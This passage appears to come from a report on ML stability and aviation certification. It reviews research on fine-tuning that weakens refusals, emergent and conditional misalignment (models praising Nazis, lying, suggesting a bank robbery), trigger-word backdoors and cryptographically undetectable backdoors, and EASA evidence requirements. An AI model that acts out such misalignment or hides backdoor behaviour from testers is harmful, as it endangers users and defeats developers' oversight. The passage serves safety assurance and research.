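| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Each comparison used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) before and after fine-tuning, so the prompt can't explain the increase. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the increase larger. The change also varied by type of request. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed than others, so a test of one category could have missed much of the change.

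Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 250, 500 and 1,000 of them into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still roughly four times the original model's 5.5%.

### Emergent misalignment

In these tests, the model complied more often with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent misalignment*, instead reported harmful answers to harmless questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way. The term "emergent misalignment" refers to this spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated subjects.

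The reported rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, extended the experiment to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each field had 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on the correct ones. Since the questions were the same, the wrong answers must have caused the difference. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly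 rob a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted in much the same way.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o but usually not in open models. They trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random choices, and scored their completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in one run. Across all 13 models, the effect increased with size (a correlation of 0.67), mostly because of the models above 200 billion parameters.

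Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size in eight open models. They trained each on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on 3,202 items. For each behaviour they measured how much of the possible deterioration occurred:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

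A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers, for 12 of the datasets, barely changed.

The two findings on size are compatible, since the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters. The training data probably explain much of the remaining difference. In Domingues and colleagues' study, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's negative results for smaller models. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they tested became misaligned. However, some of their test prompts concern harm and safety, so part of that result may be the behaviour the models were trained to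 show.

In the study by Domingues and colleagues, Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because the training method adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the study can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

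### How reliable the rates are

Most of these studies use another language model to judge the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers several times, changing the judging model and the treatment of scores exactly on the threshold, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological answers, 4.5% did. A rate of 5% after training on insecure code is therefore weak evidence that the code's insecurity caused it, unless a control trained on comparable harmless data has a much lower rate.

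A single rate also does not show which behaviour changed. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, most often in deception. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of zero on the eight questions but still a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

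*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small details of the training data can change how quickly misaligned models seem to recover. At first, a few good examples seemed to repair the models almost immediately. Most of this effect disappeared once the good and bad answers had similar lengths, and the same models could then become misaligned and recover several times. Wang and colleagues had also reported a fast repair, in which 35 small training steps reduced misalignment in their insecure-code model to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice. Answer length might have contributed to the health advice result, since advice and code usually look quite different.

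### Why a narrow task might have broad effects

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to "personas", characters that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal values into many distinct patterns, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they call the toxic persona, was more active in every misaligned model. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

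Directly strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the pattern can affect the behaviour. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviour.

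*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the original model matters. The internal values that individual questions produced before fine-tuning partly predicted the scores those questions received afterwards.

Schreiber and Goldstein emphasise the length of training. In the seven runs with insecure code that produced misalignment, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before the misalignment became significant. In five of these runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. For GPT-4o, reducing the learning rate to 3% of its default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. In the runs with medical advice, however, stopping early never avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

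These results support early stopping as a precaution, but they probably overstate its reliability. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the stopping points with the same 240 prompts they used to measure misalignment. Other prompts could reveal changes that these did not. On adversarial prompts, an early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained one.

The two explanations could both be right, since a persona might grow stronger only late in training. Others attribute the effect to the intention implied by the training data. In one of Betley and colleagues' controls, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the model did not become misaligned on the standard questions. This suggested that the implied intention mattered more than the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dickson that makes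 this control less convincing, because open models trained on the educational version were also significantly more misaligned than the original models. Domingues and colleagues note that studies support each explanation with different models and data, so nobody has tested the explanations against one another.

### Repairs that depend on the prompt

Developers can try to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing good data with the harmful data, or to repair it by training on good data afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that both methods can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the eight questions usually used to test for emergent misalignment, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

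The result changed when a system prompt required the models to write their answers as a Python string, which resembles the format of the training data. With this prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% when 20% of the training mixture was insecure code. At 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation could also give normal answers to the standard questions but misaligned ones when the prompt contained such cues.

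The subject of a question can have the same effect. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It gave them 8.7% of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned a road trip instead.

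Dubiński and colleagues still consider the repairs useful, because they often remove misalignment from ordinary prompts and make it less frequent on others. The fishing result complicates claims of stability, because the two prompts differ by one ordinary word, and a test set would contain the one that reveals the misalignment only if its developer had thought to include subjects from the training data.

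### What evidence to renew after a change

EASA's Issue 2 asks for an impact assessment before a developer reuses a trained model (objective RU-01). The developer compares the old and new intended behaviour, operating domains and performance requirements, and checks whether the documentation is adequate. For models that already have approval, EASA distinguishes four kinds of change. "Keep" in this table means that the developer may rely on evidence from the earlier project:

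| Change | EASA's example | Data evidence | Stability of training and trained model (LM-11, LM-12) | Stability of inference model (IMP-09) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installation | A function approved for one airport moves to another | Renew | Renew | Renew |
| Application | An aircraft detector has to detect drones | Renew | Renew | Renew |
| Development environment | The developer updates the model with a newer version of the training software | Mostly keep | Renew | Renew |
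| Inference platform | The model runs on different hardware | Mostly keep | Keep | Renew |

Moving to another airport leaves the task unchanged, so EASA expects the operating domain to keep the same parameters but with different limits. The stability evidence still needs renewing, because even an unchanged network will receive different inputs. A new application may need new parameters as well as new limits. A drone is much smaller than an airliner, for example, so the smallest apparent size the camera must handle would change.

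New training software can produce a different model from the same data, so all the learning objectives apply again. With new hardware, the trained model stays the same, and only its implementation needs new evidence. In all four cases, the developer also has to repeat the final checks that verification is complete.

The four cases do not cover the most common update, retraining on newer data for the same task, in the same domain and with the same tools. The development-environment column is the closest match, but it does not provide for new data. A sensible approach would be to renew the data evidence as for a new installation, and the learning and implementation evidence as for a new development environment. Together, those two columns require most of the objectives, so small, frequent updates would take a lot of work to approve.

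Fine-tuning a purchased or existing model for a new task brings two further objectives. The developer has to show that the original model suits the new requirements (RU-02) and prepare to deactivate functions that the application doesn't use (RU-03). Issue 2 does not yet cover generative language models, and RU-03 would be hard to apply to them. If a developer fine-tunes such a model to write code, its ability to give medical advice becomes an unused function, but that ability shares many weights with the coding ability. A filter could block the advice without removing the ability. Emergent misalignment appears in these unused functions, so testing only the coding task would miss it.

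### Regression suites

A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that the developer runs on every new version. The developer compares the answers case by case, as after compression, and can set separate limits for critical groups, such as allowing no losses among night landings.

Even a large test suite can miss a rare condition. Many suites grow by adding failures that users have reported, which prevents old errors from returning but does little to find new kinds. Like any test set, a suite also loses its value if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes.

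For a fine-tuned language model, the suite should include questions outside the tuned task and some that imitate the format or subject of the training data. The work on conditional misalignment shows why both are necessary. The developer should also compare the new model with one fine-tuned on similar harmless data, to tell whether the content of the data caused a change. However, no suite can include every cue that might change the model's behavior. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that ended in three chosen words. Without the words, 4.2% of its answers received the worst score; with them, 63.3% did.

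### Staged release and rollback

Developers can also compare the versions on real inputs in a shadow test, where both models process the same inputs but the system uses only the old model's answers. Negative flips can occur only where the two models disagree, so people need to check only those cases to find them. In the example with 1,000 cases, they would check between 80 and 130.

A shadow test can't show how people or equipment would respond to the new model's answers. Even if the new model outputs "turn left", the aircraft still follows the advice the pilot received from the old model, and every later input reflects that path. The test also can't reveal errors that both models share.

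In a staged release, the new model's answers take effect, but at first only for a small share of users or sites. This limits both the harm from a bad update and what the developer can learn. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new model. A failure that affects one request in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of occurring on the first day, and the chance that it has occurred at least once reaches 95% after about 30 days. Someone must also notice that the answer was wrong. The first sites may be easier for the model than later ones, and a release that begins in summer provides no evidence of how the model performs in snow. If a single failure could be catastrophic, even a small first stage is too risky without strong evidence from earlier tests.

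*Zap* (2018) describes a system for predicting what visitors to a website or app will do. Every week, the system automatically retrained its models, compared their average performance with that of earlier versions, and checked that the new version would run correctly. It then deployed the new version without further approval and archived it with its training examples and statistics, so that developers could roll back (return to the previous version) if a problem appeared. An update with 30 losses and 50 gains could easily pass a check of average performance, so this process relied on somebody noticing such losses after deployment.

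EASA's configuration management rules (CM-01) would help with rollback in aviation because they require version control and archiving, including for data sets and data-processing tools. Objective EXP-09 also calls for enough recorded data to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around a deviation and to track trends. These records make it easier to find the update that caused a problem, provided they identify the version in use.

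Restoring the old weights does not always restore the old behaviour, because identical weights can give different decisions if the serving software or hardware has changed, as the restart experiments showed. The developer therefore has to archive the whole inference setup and test the rollback before it is needed. Rollback also brings back the old model's errors. In the example, it recovers 30 right answers but loses 50. If the developer retrained because operating conditions had changed, the old model may now perform worse than its original test score suggests.

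## From stability to the absence of unintended behaviour

Regression suites and rollback deal with failures that somebody has noticed or anticipated. Before approving a safety-critical system, an authority also wants some assurance that the model won't behave in ways nobody anticipated. Stability evidence can help provide that assurance, but only as part of a longer argument.

### Errors, unused functions and dormant behaviour

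EASA defines unintended behaviour as "unexpected operations of a system in ways contrary to intended functionality". By this definition, a wrong answer isn't always unintended behaviour. If the requirements for a speech transcriber allow 10% of words to be wrong, its developers expect some mistakes. Here, the term means behaviour that the requirements neither specify nor allow. The FAA's definition, mentioned earlier, is narrower because it excludes all behaviour inside the operating domain.

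If a landing camera's network misplaces the runway edge in fog, and the requirements cover that case, this is an error. If the developer bought the network and it can also read the registration numbers of parked aircraft, that ability is an unused function, because it works as the supplier intended but no requirement covers it.

Dormant behaviour appears only under a rare condition. For example, the network might detect the runway in every ordinary image but output "no runway" when a particular pattern of lights is in view. This behaviour could be an accident of the training data, or somebody could have planted it deliberately, in which case it is called a backdoor.

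Dormant behaviour may appear in neither the test results nor the supplier's documentation. In contrast, errors occur in a representative test about as often as they will in service, and a supplier can document unused functions.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe the Overarching Properties, a framework that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. One of the properties, innocuity, requires that any part of a system not needed for the intended behaviour has no unacceptable impact. This is weaker than requiring the absence of unintended behaviour, since an unneeded function may remain if its impact is acceptable.

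### What EASA claims

Near the end of the W-shaped process, the developer checks that all the data and learning steps are complete, including the necessary coverage. According to EASA, this check "supports the confidence in the absence of unintended behaviour". It mainly reviews earlier tests and analyses, which can support this confidence without proving that unintended behaviour is absent.

Engineers can check conventional software for unintended behaviour more directly, by tracing each piece of code to a requirement and looking for code that serves none. They cannot do this with a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, point out that training data only partly make up for this, because the data describe the problem incompletely.

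### An argument in six premises

EASA doesn't set out a formal argument from stability to the absence of unintended behaviour, but one can build it from its objectives:

| Premise | Evidence needed | Main EASA objectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification: the requirements state the intended behaviour | A review of the requirements and the operating domain for gaps | DA-02, DM-08 |
| Correctness: the model meets the requirements at a set of reference inputs | Tests of every requirement against independent right answers | LM-09, LM-10 |
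| Local stability: the output stays acceptable around each reference input | Proofs or sampling for stated perturbations | LM-12, IMP-09 |
| Coverage: these regions fill the operating domain | A partition of the domain, or a representative sample | DM-08, LM-16 |
| Preservation: the running model keeps these results | A comparison with the trained model, or new proofs for the running model | IMP-06 |
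| Service conditions: inputs and model stay within the assumptions | Monitors for inputs and outputs, and integrity checks on the weights | EXP-05 to EXP-07 |

If all six premises held exactly, any input in the operating domain would lie near a reference input where the model behaves as required, and the output would stay acceptable between the two. This would rule out dormant behaviour throughout the domain, even behaviour whose trigger nobody had thought of.

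Small doubts about the premises add up. If a developer is 95% confident in each of the six premises and the doubts are independent, the confidence that all six hold is 0.95^6, or about 74%. Reaching 99% confidence in all six requires about 99.8% confidence in each. If a premise fails, the argument no longer rules out unintended behaviour, though the model may still have none.

### Incomplete requirements and wrong reference answers

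EASA (2026) acknowledges that, even for narrow aviation systems, requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a model that learns from data. Luettig and colleagues encountered this problem with ADIMA, an experimental system that identifies a device connected to an aircraft computer by measuring its voltage at different currents. As a proof of concept, it distinguishes LEDs of four colours.

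They tried to list every possible cause of unintended behaviour, including instability, drift in the data and gaps in the description of the operating domain. Even though ADIMA's classifier has only one hidden layer, they remained unsure whether the list was complete.

The problem is much greater for a general-purpose language model. Its developers can't write down the right answer to every prompt, and many prompts have several acceptable answers. They can instead specify properties that all outputs must have, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for safety requirements.

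Verification works well if the property is precise. For example, a verifier can check that a steering command never exceeds 30 degrees, but not that a model never gives dangerous medical advice, because somebody has to judge what counts as dangerous. A list of forbidden outputs covers only the harms its writers thought of.

Even with complete requirements, the reference answers may be wrong. Some of ADIMA's test measurements came from a different type of green LED, whose voltage curve resembled that of a blue one. A second network, which checks for unfamiliar inputs, did not flag the new type. Small measurement errors would probably not change the classifier's answer for such an LED, so the answer could be both stable and wrong.

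The data can contain similar mistakes. EASA uses the term "inlier" for a wrong value that looks normal, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit among readings in Celsius. If the same mistake affects both the training and test data, the model can learn it and still pass the test.

Independent evidence reduces this risk. For ADIMA, one person collected the training data, another the test data, and a third the data on cable length and temperature. A table of correct answers, like the one for ACAS Xu, would also reveal stable errors. Developers of language models rarely have such a reference, and the people who judge the models' answers may have the same misconceptions.

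### Rare conditions between the tests

A proof of local stability rules out both accidental and planted behaviour in its region, because it covers every input there. But a rare condition, like the vehicle on the runway in the earlier example, may change the input so much that it falls outside that region. A developer can verify larger regions or other kinds of change, but the proofs become harder and the right answer is more likely to change within the region.

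To see how behaviour can fall between tested inputs, suppose somebody adds units to the small network that turn off the alert in a square about 0.00003 wide, in a part of the domain where the alert should be on. If both readings run from 0 to 1, the square occupies about one billionth of the domain. The chance that a million random tests all miss it is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.999

The tests therefore miss the square 99.9% of the time. It would take about three billion tests to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Following the gradient towards a lower output wouldn't help much either, because the added units output zero outside the square and so don't affect the slope there.

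Behaviour this rare can still matter in service. If 1,000 aircraft each run a network that processes ten inputs a second for 3,000 hours a year, the fleet processes 108 billion inputs a year. Behaviour with a frequency of one in a billion would then occur about 108 times a year. The occurrences would probably come in clusters, since successive inputs are similar. Someone who knows the condition and can control the input could trigger the behaviour at any time, however rare it is in normal use.

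Meeting EASA's coverage requirement might not reveal it either. LM-16 requires an evaluation that covers all pairs of operating parameters, but a behaviour may appear only when three unusual conditions occur together. With six parameters at three levels each, there are 540 ways to fix three of the parameters. The 18 test cases described earlier cover every pair, but they cover at most 360 of these combinations and so miss at least a third.

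Full verification solves the problem for a small enough network. An exact analysis that covers every cell of the domain will find the square, because it checks every point in each cell.

Rounding the readings to two decimal places, as described earlier, also helps because it leaves only 10,201 possible inputs. A square in a random position has about a one in 100,000 chance of containing one of them, and if it did, checking all the inputs would reveal it. Neither solution is practical for camera images or unrestricted text.

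### Backdoors that efficient tests can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a dishonest trainer could hide. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing small details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank can measure accuracy on its own data, but random checks will miss behaviour on inputs that are rare in those data.

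The results depend on what the bank can inspect. If it can only submit inputs and see the outputs, a trainer can hide a backdoor in any model so that no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, and assumes that nobody can forge them efficiently.

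For certain training methods, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for Random Fourier Features and for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. To plant the backdoor, the trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers.

The proof for Random Fourier Features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) cannot be solved efficiently. The proof for ReLU networks assumes that a faint pattern in random data cannot be found efficiently. Most researchers believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

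These results also limit stability proofs. In a backdoored classifier, every input has a close neighbour that receives the other decision, so a sound verifier can never certify the classifier as stable out to that distance. If an efficient sound verifier regularly certified clean classifiers from the same training method, it could distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the proof shows no efficient method can do. Such a verifier must therefore almost always fail to certify the clean classifiers too, even if they are stable.

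The theorems describe how the difficulty of verification grows with network size, so they don't rule out exact verification of small networks. They also don't show that networks in service contain backdoors or that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result for fully inspectable models a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

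They also suggest that backdoors planted by altering training data would probably be detectable, because altered data tend to leave statistical traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title.

A developer can also try to prevent or disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider three approaches:

- The trainer can prove that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly. The random numbers must also come from a trustworthy source. This suits a company that supplies only computing power, but not one that also designs the training.
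- The buyer can train the model a little further. This may not help, because the backdoors based on signatures can persist through further training.
- The system can add random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing. This works if the buyer knows how much a backdoored input can differ from an ordinary one. A trainer who knows the planned noise can design the backdoor to withstand it, and enough noise to disable the backdoor may make the network useless.

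For a small aircraft network, it may be simpler to control the training directly by using trusted staff and archiving the data and random numbers. A buyer of a large model usually can't do this and has to rely on the supplier.

### Changes to the model and its surroundings

A backdoor or another fault may also stay inactive until the model changes. Some models behaved normally in tests and showed unwanted behaviour only after compression or fine-tuning. Even thorough testing of the original version is therefore not enough.

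For an aircraft network, the developer can freeze the model, repeat the property checks on the running version, and use integrity checks to detect later changes to the weights. The developer of a language model that others can download can't test every version that users might create by compression or fine-tuning, so whoever changes the model has to take responsibility for the evidence.

The inputs may also change in service. EASA asks for monitors that check whether inputs, outputs and the model's confidence remain within their limits. A trigger made up of individually normal values could pass the input check, and confidence can be misleading. When Luettig and colleagues connected motors or left the connection empty, ADIMA's classifier was always wrong, usually with 100% confidence.

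Mistaking such a device for an LED could start a fire, so ADIMA doesn't rely on the classifier alone. The second network reconstructs each voltage curve, and a large error means the curve is unfamiliar. The error was typically about 0.00006 for intact LEDs and 0.1 for unknown devices. The error clearly separated the motors, but not the unusual green LED.

A backup can limit the damage if a monitor fails. Zhao and colleagues describe a simpler, verified classifier that takes over when the main one has low confidence. The main classifier may be wrong even when its confidence is high, so a backup that checks every output would be safer.

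Two classifiers may also fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each classifier fails on 10% of these but never on the rest. Each fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on the same input once in a million. If their failures are independent only among the difficult inputs, this happens once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

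### Deactivating functions and looking inside

RU-03, EASA's objective on deactivating unused functions, can be easy to meet if each function has its own output. Suppose the small network had a second output, z = h1 + h2, that the application didn't need. Deleting the two weights that lead to z would remove that output and leave y unchanged.

The hidden units h1 and h2 would remain because y needs them too. The functions of a language model overlap far more than this, so a developer usually has to rely on filters and trained refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals in experiments by Qi and colleagues, so developers need to check again after each change to the model that a function is still inactive.

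RU-03 also works only for functions that somebody has identified. The developer can deactivate a documented ability to read registration numbers, but cannot list a dormant behaviour that has not been found.

Development explainability might help to find unintended behaviour. EASA's objective EXP-02 lists the absence of unintended behaviours as one purpose of explanations for engineers and authorities. Some methods show which inputs most strongly activate a part of the network, and others show which pixels most influenced a particular output. For example, if a landing network's "runway" signal responded strongly to fire engines, engineers could investigate before this caused an error in operation.

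Suspicious findings are useful evidence of unintended behaviour, but their absence is much weaker evidence that a model has none. OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona described earlier by comparing a model before and after a change that they knew had made it misaligned. An engineer looking for an unknown behaviour has no such comparison. For the training methods covered by Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger result, even someone with full access to the weights can't efficiently detect a planted backdoor.

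EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and acknowledges that its development process may not make the inner design of neural networks sufficiently transparent. Luettig and colleagues set the explainability objectives aside because ADIMA doesn't interact with the crew. That reason seems too narrow, since the explainability objectives for development are meant for engineers, authorities and accident investigators.

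### Estimating how often the model fails

Zhao and colleagues replace the claim of absence with an estimate of how often the model fails. Their main measure is the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act:

failure probability = the sum, over all inputs x, of the probability of x in service, counting only inputs on which the model is wrong

The probabilities of the inputs form the operational profile. If 2% of landings are on wet runways and the model fails on a tenth of those, they contribute 0.2 percentage points to the failure probability.

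Stability proofs can provide a first upper limit on the failure probability. If proved regions around correctly classified inputs contain 97% of the inputs in service, the failure probability is at most 3%. This assumes that the verifier has no errors and that the right answer doesn't change within a region. For the Airbus networks, where 1,000 boxes cover almost none of the volume, a uniform profile would give a valid but useless limit of practically 100%.

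Zhao and colleagues then add evidence from operation through conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian analysis starts by assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000", and uses the least favourable distribution consistent with it.

Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of at most one in 10,000. Let c be the initial confidence in a stricter limit a, b the required limit, and n the number of demands without a failure. In the least favourable case, the failure probability is either exactly a or just above b, so the confidence in meeting the requirement is

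c(1 − a)^n / [c(1 − a)^n + (1 − c)(1 − b)^n]

With c = 0.9 and a = 0.00001, about 8,300 demands without a failure raise the confidence to 95%, and 30,000 raise it to 99.3%. If the initial confidence is 50%, reaching 95% takes about 33,000 demands. The number of demands needed therefore depends heavily on the initial confidence, and Zhao and colleagues consider how to set it rigorously an open problem.

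The calculation also assumes that the model and the operational profile don't change, and that demands are independent of each other. Successive camera images are not independent, so 10,000 images from one landing are far less informative than 10,000 landings.

The main limitation for dormant behaviour is that a low failure probability doesn't rule it out. A trigger with a frequency of one in a billion hardly affects a limit of one in 10,000, so the reliability claim can be true even if the trigger exists. This may be acceptable if the concern is accidental failures with limited consequences. It isn't enough when an attacker can choose the inputs, because those inputs don't follow the operational profile. A single failure probability also treats all failures alike, so a developer needs separate limits for the most dangerous ones.

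### The strongest claims for two kinds of model

For each premise, the best available evidence differs greatly between a small aircraft network and a large language model:

| Premise | Small network with a few numerical inputs | General-purpose language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Stated input ranges and output limits | A partial list of desired and forbidden behaviour |
| Correctness | Comparison with a table or physical model | Judgements by people or other models |
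| Local stability | Exact proofs | Tests with prompts of equivalent meaning |
| Coverage | Proofs for every cell of the domain | A sample of prompts and targeted searches |
| Preservation | New proofs or a limit on the difference | Case-by-case comparison over repeated runs |
| Service conditions | Range checks and an independent limit on the output | Filters, usage monitoring and user reports |

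For the small network, a developer may be able to prove that every input within the stated ranges produces an output within the required limits. The proof depends on correct requirements, a sound verifier and hardware that works as assumed. If it covers the whole domain, it rules out rare triggers inside the domain, including planted ones. It does not cover sensor values outside the stated ranges or behaviour that the requirements fail to forbid.

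For the language model, the strongest general claim is statistical. If a million independent prompts, representative of a stated use, produce no unacceptable answers, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate of such answers in that use is below about three in a million for the tested version and settings. If the judge overlooks 10% of unacceptable answers, the limit rises to about 3.3 in a million.

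At 100 million requests a day, a rate of three in a million would still mean 300 unacceptable answers a day. The claim doesn't cover attackers or new uses, and it doesn't justify saying that a behaviour is absent.

A developer can make a stronger claim about a language model by restricting what the surrounding system does with its output. For example, ordinary software could accept only four commands from the model. Engineers could then prove that the system never executes any other command, whatever prompt the model receives. The proof would not show that the model chooses the right command, so each of the four must be safe in any situation where the software accepts it.
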